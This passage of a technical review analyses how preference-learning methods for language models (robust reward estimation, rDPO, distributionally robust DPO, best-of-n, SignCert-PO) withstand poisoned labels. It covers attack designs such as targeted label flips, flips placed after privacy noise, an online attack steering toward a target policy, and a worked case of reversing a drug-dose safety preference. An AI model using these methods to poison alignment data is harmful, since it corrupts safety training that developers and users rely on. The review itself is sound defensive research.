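An attacker who can also edit text could add pairs with extreme features. Mandal and colleagues therefore first estimate the features' spread using a method that tolerates outliers, and filter out pairs that don't fit the estimate. They then search for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)N pairs that together have the highest likelihood, alternating between keeping the pairs that are most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those pairs. Unlike Trim-K, which selects pairs to remove without using their labels, this method removes the pairs whose labels fit worst.

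Trimming can make the estimate worse because it cannot distinguish honest dissent from corruption when all the pairs are alike. In the example with 60 wins for A and 40 for B, trimming with ε = 10% drops ten wins for B, because those are the less likely ones. The remaining 60–30 count gives a reward difference of 0.69 instead of 0.41. If the attacker flipped ten wins for A, the honest count was 70–30 and the honest difference 0.85, so trimming improves the estimate. But if the attacker flipped ten wins for B, the honest count was 50–50 and the honest difference 0, so trimming moves the estimate further from the truth.

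Mandal and colleagues give their error under uniform coverage as ε^(1−o(1)), which is almost proportional to ε when ε is very small. The exact expression is ε·exp(√ln(1/(2δε))), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it equals about 0.14, or 14 times ε.

An earlier version of their theorem lacked a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues traced the omission to a reversed inequality in the proof. The July 2026 version includes a factor of e^(2L), where L is an upper bound on the length of the features.

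### Choosing a policy cautiously

Without uniform coverage, the data may leave the reward almost undetermined in some directions. A learner that simply maximises the estimated reward might then choose responses that score highly only because of a few poisoned pairs.

Both groups respond with pessimism. The learner builds a confidence set, which contains every reward that could plausibly have produced the data given sampling error and a corrupt fraction of ε. For each policy, it then finds the reward in the set that makes the policy look worst compared with the reference policy. It outputs the policy whose worst case is best. If one policy has an estimated advantage of 0.5 ± 0.1 and another 0.8 ± 1.0, a pessimistic learner picks the first.

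The proof is short. Let J(π) be a policy's true advantage over the reference policy and W(π) its worst case. If the confidence set contains the true reward, then W(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. For the chosen policy π̂ and any target policy π†,

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π†) − W(π̂) ≤ J(π†) − W(π†).

The last step holds because π̂ has the best worst case. The loss is therefore at most the uncertainty about the target policy, no matter how little information the data contain about other policies. But if the learner sets ε too low, the confidence set may exclude the true reward, and then the guarantee fails.

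For label corruption, the resulting loss is at most a constant times

√(dκ) · (√ε/γ + √(d/N)/γ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The square root of ε comes from concentrated attacks. If the attacker flips every label in a fraction ε of the pairs, and no other pairs concern the same feature, the reward differences in those pairs may be wrong by about 1. The average squared error over the dataset is then about ε, and its square root is √ε. If a good policy depends heavily on this feature, κ is large, so the bound on the loss is large too.

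Mandal and colleagues get a weaker bound on the error, about ε^(1/4), under a similar condition. They study sequences of H decisions in an environment the learner doesn't know, so computing a policy's value requires another learning algorithm that tolerates corruption. That algorithm returns values with an error f of about √ε. To search the confidence set, the learner also needs slopes, which it estimates from differences between values at nearby points. If the points are a distance μ apart, errors in the values add about f/μ to the error, and the spacing adds about μ. The best choice is μ = √f, which leaves an error of about √f, or ε^(1/4).

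They improve this to √ε with an algorithm that returns the slope directly. This algorithm needs another coverage condition, which limits how heavily the learner must weight the data's features to reproduce the target policy's average features.

DPO has no pessimistic step. Zhou and colleagues' bound for log-linear policies also grows with √ε, but κ is the worst value over every policy in the class, which can be far larger. They cite earlier work showing that ordinary DPO needs coverage this broad. For a given range of rewards, their bound also grows in proportion to 1/β.

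| Result | What the attacker can change | Coverage needed | Growth of the loss with ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Text and labels | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Text and labels | Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Text and labels | Relative condition number and average features of the target policy | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model | Labels | Uniform | ε |
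| Zhou and colleagues, reward model | Labels | Relative condition number | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Labels | All policies in the class | √ε |

### What the constants do to these rates

At ε = 1%, the three main rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, but the factors in front of them matter more. With 384 features, as in the tests of Trim-K, and reward differences of up to 3, which corresponds to 95% agreement among annotators, 1/γ is 22 and ξ is at most 1/384. Even with unlimited data and uniform coverage, the bound on the error in any reward difference is then at least 0.01 × 22 × 384 = 85. The loss can't exceed 3, so the bound is vacuous unless the attacker has flipped less than about 0.035% of the labels, or 30 pairs out of 86,000.

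The bound with √ε is no better, since it comes to 43 even with κ = 1 and without its unspecified constant. These calculations also assume fairly modest rewards. Zhou and colleagues treat weights whose length grows like √d as typical, and for such weights 1/γ could be as high as 3 × 10⁸ with 384 features.

The ε^(1/4) result of Mandal and colleagues also requires a very large dataset. When each trajectory has a single step, N must be at least of order d⁵/ε³, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ comparisons with 384 features and 1% corruption. Their result under uniform coverage requires far fewer comparisons, but ξ must be at least 5ε. In 384 dimensions, with feature differences of length at most 1, this limits ε to about 0.05%.

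Some of this looseness comes from the problem itself rather than the proofs. Zhou and colleagues point to a lower bound of order dε for learning from corrupted numerical rewards, and argue that it carries over to preferences because they contain less information. The citation example helps explain the factor d. If the pairs are split equally among 384 features, each feature is at issue in 0.26% of the data, so an attacker who can change 1% of the labels could rewrite every label about any three features.

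Under uniform coverage, the upper and lower bounds can therefore match in their dependence on d and ε, apart from the factor 1/γ. Under the weaker condition, the known lower bound is of order ε while the best known upper bound is of order √ε, so nobody knows whether a better algorithm exists.

### Does it matter whether privacy noise comes before or after the attack?

Some developers flip labels at random to protect annotators' privacy. This noise also limits how much poisoned data can change the trained model, but Zhou and colleagues show that it can make the true reward harder to recover, depending on when the attacker acts.

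Suppose the privacy mechanism flips each label with probability q. This shrinks the difference between wins and losses by a factor of 1 − 2q, so the learner multiplies it by c = 1/(1 − 2q) to compensate. If the attacker flips labels before the mechanism runs, the noise shrinks the effects of the attack and of the uncorrupted labels by the same factor, and the correction restores both. If the attacker flips labels afterwards, the noise doesn't shrink the attack's effect, but the correction still multiplies it by c.

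At a privacy parameter of η = 1, q is 27% and c is 2.2, so a 5% attack on the noisy labels moves the estimated share of wins by 11 percentage points. At η = 0.1, c is 20, and the same attack could move it by 100 points. An attack on the noisy labels is realistic when users' own devices add the noise, because a malicious user can skip that step and submit any label.

In Zhou and colleagues' bounds, the corruption term is c times as large when the attack comes second. They expect this factor to be unavoidable under uniform coverage, but believe √c may be achievable without such coverage. Sampling error grows by the factor c in either order.

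They also trained GPT2-large on 1,697 synthetic pairs about personal finance, using a form of DPO that corrects for random flips. With 10% corruption and η = 0.5, the model's responses beat those of the starting model 64.4% of the time when corruption came first and 58.6% when it came second. At η = 1, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%, with standard deviations of about five points. They chose which labels to corrupt at random, so the experiment did not test a worst-case attack. Their way of combining noise and corruption also left more wrong labels when corruption came second (about 44%, compared with 40%, at η = 0.5), which alone might explain the difference between the two orders.

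### Outlier terms for individual pairs

If the number of corrupt pairs grows more slowly than the dataset, ε approaches zero and the learner can in principle recover the true reward. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method for this case, called R3M. It gives each pair its own correction δᵢ, so that the probability of the recorded preference becomes

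σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + δᵢ).

A large δᵢ lets the model explain a surprising label without changing the reward. To stop the model from explaining every label this way, the loss includes a penalty λ|δᵢ| for each pair. An absolute-value (ℓ1) penalty sets most corrections to exactly zero. For a reward difference z, the best correction is

δᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − z, 0},

so training takes hardly any longer than usual.

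The formula effectively caps the weight of each pair's gradient at λ, so a flipped label on a clear-cut pair has less influence than before. In the 60–40 example, setting λ = 0.5 raises the estimated difference from 0.41 to 0.69. Trimming ten pairs has the same effect, because both methods treat the minority labels as mistaken.

For k corrupt pairs, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the reward differences is at most

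(16k/N + C·m/N)/γ²,

where m is the number of prompt-response combinations, each with its own reward, and C is a constant. The error vanishes if k grows more slowly than N and m stays fixed. But in a dataset where nearly every response appears only once, m grows with N. Bukharin and colleagues say that the result extends to linear rewards on features, which would avoid this problem. With a constant 1% of corrupt pairs, the bound on the root-mean-square error is above 1.6 even with the most favourable γ.

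The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training. The proof sets the penalty to 1/N in a loss that averages over pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 for each pair. At that value the cap never applies, all the corrections are zero and R3M is identical to maximum likelihood, so the theorem describes how well maximum likelihood itself tolerates sparse corruption. It also assumes each label stays random after the perturbation, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses labels directly.

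The evidence for the corrections is experimental, and λ was tuned in those experiments. In one test on simulated robots, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the preference labels on the pairs with the largest true reward differences. The table shows the return as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

| Robot | Method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
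| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| | R3M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| | R3M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| | R3M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R3M usually helped a little, but with 25% of labels flipped, both methods failed.

Bukharin and colleagues also added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on a set of summaries. With Claude 3 Sonnet judging 800 test prompts per task, the new version beat the starting model in 64% of dialogues and 62% of summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO. Filtering out suspicious pairs and retraining did about as well on summaries but worse on dialogue, and took twice the computation. The method gave nonzero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These tests used the original labels, and further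 tests flipped labels at random, but none used flips chosen by an attacker.

### Ranking from redundant comparisons

When the same responses appear in many comparisons, a learner can sometimes remove the corruption completely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add along a chain, so if A leads B by 1 in log-odds and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. If an attacker changes the A–C comparisons so that C leads by 2, the three figures are inconsistent, though the learner can't tell which is wrong.

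With five responses, there are three indirect routes from A to C, one through each of the other responses. The corrupted figure conflicts with all three, while each uncorrupted figure conflicts with at most one of its own indirect routes. The learner can therefore identify the corrupted figure and recover the correct ranking, even if the attacker flipped every label that figure is based on.

This works only if a minority of the comparisons involving each response are corrupt. If the attacker shifts two of A's four figures by the same amount, the explanation that those two are wrong is no simpler than the explanation that the other two are. Preference datasets for language models rarely have enough redundancy. In the data of Bai and colleagues, for example, most responses appear only once. The rankings by Ouyang and colleagues' contractors contain many chains, but all the pairs in a ranking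 come from one person, so a malicious contractor can rank the responses in a wrong order that contains no contradictions.

### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to several interacting agents, each with its own reward and preference labels. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change. For n agents, it grows like n·ε^(1−o(1)) under uniform coverage, and like n√ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could deviate from it.

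Neither algorithm is practical to run. The one for uniform coverage evaluates every possible combination of strategies. Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow joint random recommendations and none can expect to gain by deciding in advance to ignore them. The error again grows like n√ε, and the running time is quasi-polynomial, which is slightly worse than polynomial.

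### When the learner can ask for more comparisons

A learner that is still collecting data can check doubtful responses instead of avoiding them. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a method that compares each new response with a fixed reference response several times and converts the share of comparisons it wins into a reward. The method stops collecting feedback on a response once all the reward functions that still fit the data give it roughly the same value.

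The attacker leaves the comparisons alone when a response matches a chosen target policy. For any other response, the attacker replaces the labels with random ones that make the response's reward look like zero. If the response has a true reward of 1 and the reference has 0, the response should win 73% of the time, and the attack lowers this to 50%. Drawing new labels changes about half of them, although flipping 23% of all labels from wins to losses would have the same effect. The attack can succeed with few corrupted labels because the learner comes to favor the target policy and stops requesting comparisons for other responses.

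The defence raises the estimated rewards by an amount that depends on how many labels the attacker can change. For example, if the attacker can flip at most 10 of 100 comparisons, a response that won 50 of them may really have won 60, so the learner should keep trying it until it has enough evidence to rule that out. A fixed dataset calls for pessimism instead, because the learner has no chance to discover a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested their defence in simulations and report a proof that it withstands any attacker who stays within a known limit on changed labels. If that limit stays fixed while honest comparisons keep arriving, the corrupt fraction shrinks and the learner can eventually find the best policy. Nobody can guarantee this against an attacker who controls a constant share of the annotators.

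## Do methods built for random label errors withstand chosen ones?

If an attacker chooses which labels to flip and controls a constant share of them, some error remains however many comparisons the learner collects, but the error can disappear if labels flip at random. *Provably Robust DPO* proves this for labels that each flip independently with the same known probability q < 1/2. For log-linear policies with good coverage, its bound on the gap in average true reward between the best policy and the learned one shrinks in proportion to 1/((1 − 2q)√N), where N is the number of comparisons. Reaching a given accuracy under this bound therefore takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at q = 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

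"Provably robust" here means a recovery guarantee that holds with high probability over the random flips, not for every set of flips an attacker could choose.

### A loss that cancels random flips

Let z be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours the response that the annotator really preferred. The DPO loss on the correct label is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and the loss on the reversed label is ℓ(−z). The researchers' method, rDPO, replaces the usual loss on each pair with

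[(1 − q) · (loss on the recorded label) − q · (loss on its reverse)] / (1 − 2q).

With probability 1 − q the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − q)ℓ(z) − qℓ(−z). With probability q it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − q)ℓ(−z) − qℓ(z). The expected numerator is

[(1 − q)² − q²]ℓ(z) + [q(1 − q) − q(1 − q)]ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2q)ℓ(z).

The loss on the wrong label cancels, and dividing by 1 − 2q leaves exactly the clean loss. The same correction works for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

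The calculation fails at the step that weights the two cases by 1 − q and q, because this requires every pair to have the same chance of a flip. Once an attacker has chosen the flips, the chance is 1 for some pairs and 0 for the rest. Suppose that a share p of the labels on some topic are wrong. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the average corrected loss on that topic is

ℓ(z) + z(p − q)/(1 − 2q).

The second term is zero only if p equals q. If p is larger, the term pushes the policy to lower z and eventually to rank the responses in the wrong order. A flip rate of q over the whole dataset doesn't prevent this, because an excess of flips on one topic and a shortage on another affect different responses.

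The developer doesn't know q either, and the researchers suggest tuning it by cross-validation. But the labels alone may not determine it. A 60 to 40 split could reflect honest disagreement, or annotators who split 75 to 25 and then had 30% of their labels flipped at random.

### Twenty flips on a rare topic

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 20 compare a cautious and a careless answer to a question about drug doses. Honest annotators prefer the cautious answer in 15 of the 20. If 2% of all labels flip at random, about 20 labels change, but on average only 0.4 are in this topic. An attacker with 20 flips can reverse every label in the topic. The table gives the fitted reward difference in favour of the cautious answer, assuming no other pairs influence it.

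| Flips | Count on the topic | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss, q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 to 5 | 1.10 | – |
| 2% at random | 14.8 to 5.2 on average | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 20 chosen | 5 to 15 | −1.10 | −1.15 |

The correction repairs the damage from random flips but slightly worsens the damage from chosen ones. Random flips have about a one in four million chance of reversing this majority. The attacker needs six flips to reverse it, so a budget of 20 flips is enough for three topics of this size.

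Assuming a higher flip rate q as a precaution makes the attack more effective. With q = 20%, the corrected difference after the attack is −2.40. As with attacks that come after privacy noise, the correction multiplies the labels' influence by 1/(1 − 2q). This restores the influence that random flips remove, but it also enlarges the effect of flips chosen by an attacker.

### Training against every nearby distribution

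Distributionally robust training doesn't require errors to be random. The developer picks a distance ρ and minimises the highest average loss over all data distributions within ρ of the training data. The method is mainly meant to prepare for change after release, when users may ask different questions or have different tastes, but it can also cover poisoning. If the clean data lie within ρ of the training data, the average loss on the clean data can't exceed the highest average loss within that distance.

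Whether chosen flips stay within ρ depends on how the method measures distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. If reversing a label counts as a distance of 1, flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves the data by at most ε, so setting ρ = 1% covers every attack that flips up to 1% of the labels. The worst-case loss is also easy to compute in this case. Reversing a label with margin z adds z to that example's loss, so the worst k flips raise the average loss by the sum of the k largest positive margins, divided by N.

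The published Wasserstein version, WDPO, uses a different approximation. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, it penalises the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the responses' features. A label flip replaces the feature difference v with −v, which is usually a large change, so the penalty doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the loss when labels are flipped.

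KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence, so the worst-case distribution can reweight the pairs in the dataset but not add new ones. The original version of a flipped pair is normally missing from the received data, so the clean dataset lies outside the permitted range however large ρ is. Inserted pairs, however, can be removed by giving them zero weight. If 1% of the received pairs are insertions, the clean data are at a distance of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01.

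Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, define separate ranges for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. The label part lets each recorded preference be wrong with a probability of up to ρ. The worst case has a simple form,

ℓ(z) + ρ · max(z, 0),

where z is now the margin in favour of the recorded label. The extra term stops the policy from becoming too confident. For ρ = 10%, the loss on a single pair is lowest at z = ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing z.

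This covers random errors even if their rate varies from pair to pair, as long as it never exceeds ρ. A label an attacker has flipped is wrong with probability 1, so even one such label puts the clean data outside the range. Jian and Yang's poisoning tests used ρ between 0.05 and 0.2. A developer can't raise ρ to 1, because from ρ = ½ upwards the best margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the labels. TPO's loss can still exceed the clean loss when there are few flips. It does so whenever the k largest positive margins add up to at most ρ times the sum of all positive margins.

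Jian and Yang also prove that, as the dataset grows, the trained weights approach the values that minimise the worst-case loss around the distribution that produced the data. If that distribution includes poison, collecting more of the same data does not remove the poison's effect.

Dr. DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), works in the opposite direction from a worst-case method. It minimises

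−β′ log(average of exp(−loss/β′)),

where β′ is a separate setting from DPO's β. This gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that many of them have wrong labels. With β′ = 1, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded preference. The result is never higher than the ordinary average loss, so it provides no upper limit on the clean loss. One of the paper's own tests, on film reviews, concerns a different problem. The researchers added low-quality responses to the reference model's training data and left the preference pairs unchanged.

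### A good average can hide a reversed topic

Even when the permitted range contains the clean data, the resulting limit applies only to the average loss. Suppose annotators split 75 to 25 on every topic in the 1,000-pair dataset, and the model fits each topic exactly. The average loss is then 0.562. Reversing the 20 labels on drug doses raises the loss on that topic by 0.55, measured against honest labels, but the topic makes up only 2% of the data, so the overall average rises by 0.011, to 0.573.

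The Wasserstein limit for 20 flips would be 0.562 + 20 × 1.10/1,000 = 0.584. This limit is correct, but an attack could stay within it and still completely reverse the answer about drug doses. To rule that out, the developer would need a separate limit for drug doses that allows for all 20 flips falling on that topic's 20 pairs.

TPO's group weights don't solve this problem. They emphasize groups with a high loss, which helps when a small group has honest labels that the model fits poorly. If an attacker wrote most of the group's labels, the extra weight trains the model more heavily on the poisoned labels.

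### Random and chosen flips compared

The original tests of rDPO used randomly flipped labels. The researchers trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they applied the correction to a separate reward model, it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

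The Trim-K researchers also tested rDPO and the distributionally robust methods in their largest Stanford experiment, with the same three attacks on 30% of the labels. They gave rDPO the correct flip rate. The table again shows the KL divergence from clean DPO, so lower values are better.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
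| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Targeted flips do seven times as much damage as the same number of random ones under ordinary DPO, and over 100 times as much under rDPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, rDPO reduces the divergence to a quarter under random flips but nearly quadruples it under the targeted attack. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, rDPO multiplies the labels' total influence by 2.5, which is the right adjustment for random flips but harmful for targeted ones.

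Dr. DPO does worse than DPO under all three kinds of flips. The researchers suggest that once the policy has begun to fit the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them have a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight and they do less to correct the policy.

The attacks barely change the policies trained with WDPO and KLDPO, but those policies are almost as far from clean DPO when there is no attack. In this test, WDPO's penalty grows with the distance from the reference weights, as does the quadratic penalty that helped DPO and Trim-K, so the two probably work in much the same way. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with above-average loss, which would discourage the policy from becoming confident about any comparison that others contradict. A policy that ignored the labels completely would be even more stable, so the value of this stability depends on how much the policy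 still learns from honest preferences, which the divergence from clean DPO doesn't measure directly.

The researchers tested the four existing methods only at 30% flips. They left these methods out of their experiments with 5% to 20% targeted flips, so it is unclear how much harm the correction does at more realistic attack sizes.

Jian and Yang compared DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and the label part of TPO at six flip rates from 10% to 40%. They trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on synthetic preferences about the emotions in short texts, then measured its accuracy on clean test pairs. One attack flipped labels at random, and the other flipped labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences, as scored by the model that had produced the labels.

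All four methods became less accurate as the flip rate rose. Under random flips, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat DPO and was about level with Dr. DPO. Under the chosen flips, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO was the most accurate at high ones. Dr. DPO did poorly on the Stanford data, but the attack there was different. A model trained mostly on honest labels assigns a low probability to a flipped label on a clear-cut pair, so giving that label less weight helps. Targeted flips all support the same alternative policy, which makes them harder to recognise as errors.

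The comparison also favours the defender more than a real attack would. Jian and Yang tuned each method on clean validation pairs, which a developer with poisoned data may not have. They capped the flip rate that rDPO could assume at 20%, even when the true rate was higher, which may have limited its performance under heavy random noise. The attack did not target any particular prompt, and average accuracy would barely reflect an attack that did.

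### The case for these methods

Defenders of methods built for random errors can reply that honest mistakes are far more common than sabotage. *Provably Robust DPO* describes preference data as often inherently noisy, and the low agreement among annotators in the data of Bai and colleagues and of Ouyang and colleagues is consistent with this. No source appears to have measured how many wrong labels are deliberate. A developer who trusts the annotators may reasonably prefer a method that removes most of the effect of random errors to one that guards against an attack that may never happen.

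These methods also add little computation. rDPO's correction only changes the weight of each pair, and the outlier terms of Bukharin and colleagues add similarly little. For the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, the full version of TPO added about 15 minutes to a training run on two GPUs, with roughly one minute of that coming from the label part. Average scores on six general benchmarks were between 28.0 and 29.0 for DPO, WDPO, Dr. DPO and TPO. However, on the emotion data without added flips or shifts, Dr. DPO was two to five percentage points less accurate than DPO.

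The risk of using rDPO depends mainly on the assumed flip rate. At 5%, the correction multiplies the labels' influence by only 1.1, so it gives an attacker little extra power. At 40%, where rDPO did well on film reviews, it multiplies their influence by 5.

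## Does a guarantee on the reward model carry over to the policy trained on it?

Most certificates for reward models cover responses chosen in advance, such as the two responses in a held-out pair. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own responses and learns to favor the ones that score highest. If poisoned data has raised the score of a kind of response that nobody tested, the policy may learn to produce it.

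Suppose a reward model scores nearly all responses to a prompt about equally, but scores one harmful response 2 points higher. The reference policy writes this response once in 10,000 attempts. A test on 2,000 pairs of the reference policy's responses has a two in three chance of not including it, so a developer could certify every pair without testing the harmful response. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the harmful response by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained policy writes it almost every time.

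Ordinary errors in a reward model cause the same problem without an attacker. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' 2023 finding that a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small reward model agreed with the larger one that had labelled its training data. Agreement on the responses of a policy in training fell toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

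Even a certificate covering the order of all responses would not be enough to protect the policy, because the policy depends on their scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have arbitrarily large errors in its scores. In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, an attacker who flips ten of B's wins leaves A in first place, but training then multiplies A's odds against B by about 4,800 instead of 58.

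### What a bound on every reward implies

A bound on the rewards of all possible responses does carry over. Let r be the clean reward and r′ the poisoned one, and suppose they differ by at most d on every response to a prompt. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides it by Z(x). Poisoning changes the exponential by a factor between e^(−d/β) and e^(d/β). Z(x) is a weighted sum of these exponentials, so it changes by a factor in the same range. In the worst case the two changes work in opposite directions, which gives

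|log π′(y|x) − log π(y|x)| ≤ 2d/β.

The table shows the largest factor by which a response's probability can change.

| Reward bound d | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

Ono and colleagues used values of β between 0.005 and 0.1 in their main experiments, so the right-hand columns are realistic. With β = 0.1, a bound of d = 0.5 allows a response's probability to change by a factor of e¹⁰, and an attack could nearly achieve this. If poison raises the reward of one response by 0.5 and lowers all the others by 0.5, that response's probability can rise from one in a million to about 2%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds a similar exponential dependence on the penalty when comparing a policy trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on the true reward.

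The average quality of the responses is better protected. Changing every reward by at most d changes any policy's objective, its average reward minus the KL penalty, by at most d. The poisoned policy has the highest objective under the poisoned rewards, so under the clean rewards its objective is at most 2d below the clean policy's. This limit doesn't depend on β. But a rare harmful response hardly affects the average. For example, one that makes up 2% of the output and scores 1 point lower than the rest lowers the average reward by only 0.02.

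A linear reward model with fixed features and a penalty on its weights can provide the necessary bound, because a limit on how far the weights move applies to all responses at once. In the earlier example with 86,000 pairs and feature differences of length at most 1, 42 flips cannot reverse a ranking with a margin of 0.5, but with β = 0.1 they could change the odds between two responses by a factor of 132. A guarantee that no odds more than double would cover at most five flips.

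This calculation also assumes that the reference policy is not poisoned and that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, which may keep the policy closer to the reference policy, but the formula then no longer describes the trained policy.

### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let y be the response that the clean model would choose and y′ the poisoned model's choice from the same candidates. If poisoning moves each candidate's reward by at most d, then

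r(y′) ≥ r′(y′) − d ≥ r′(y) − d ≥ r(y) − 2d.

The chosen response is therefore at most 2d worse by the clean reward, for any n. The bound only has to hold for the n candidates, so the developer can compute it after sampling them, for example from the median of separately trained reward models.

Best-of-n also limits the effect of a poisoned reward model, however bad the poisoning. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n samples is harmful, so it can raise the chance of harm by at most a factor of n. With n = 32, a response that has a one-in-a-million chance per sample is returned with a probability below 32 in a million. The limit weakens when the developer fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses and repeats the process. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds with n = 32. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution exactly, three rounds could raise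 a probability by a factor of up to 32³, or about 33,000, but the growth they observed was much slower.

A bound on the average error is much weaker than a bound on every candidate's error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of e² on the reference policy's responses, and prove that the loss from best-of-n can grow like e√n, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because all the error may fall on a fraction 1/n of the responses. Each of those can then have an error of e√n while the mean squared error remains e², and a sample of n responses will probably include one. With e = 0.02, the error on such a response could be 0.11 for n = 32 and 2 for n = 10,000.

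Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ²-divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The best policy then multiplies each reference probability by

max{(r(x, y) − λ(x))/β, 0},

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. They developed the method for ordinary reward errors, but its formula also has a consequence for poisoning. If every reward moves by at most d, so does λ(x), and the multiplier changes by at most 2d/β. With d = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier can increase by at most 10, so a one-in-a-million response gains at most ten in a million instead of becoming 22,000 times as likely. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the same β doesn't give the two penalties the same strength.

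### How much change reverses an update?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy through many small updates, and a poisoned reward model harms the policy by pushing some of them in the wrong direction. In the training method that Ono and colleagues study, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage Aⱼ is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

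Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would reverse the sign. The last layer multiplies a list of features hⱼ by weights w. Let h̄ be the average features of the group. Changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δ·(hⱼ − h̄). The most damaging δ of a given length points along hⱼ − h̄ or directly against it, so the sign cannot change while the length of δ is below

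Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

A response has a small radius Δⱼ if its reward is close to the group's average or its features are unusual.

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − c/Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the response's radius and c is the size of the change the developer wants to guard against. With c = 0.2, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and features 0.7 away from the average has a radius of 0.71 and keeps 72% of its advantage. A response with an advantage of 0.1 and a distance of 0.8 has a radius of only 0.125, so its multiplier is −0.6, and training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. Ono and colleagues set c separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50%, gets a negative multiplier.

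The method was tested on summarising Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A stronger model provided the training preferences and judged the results. The table shows how often the policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Best rival method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
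| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

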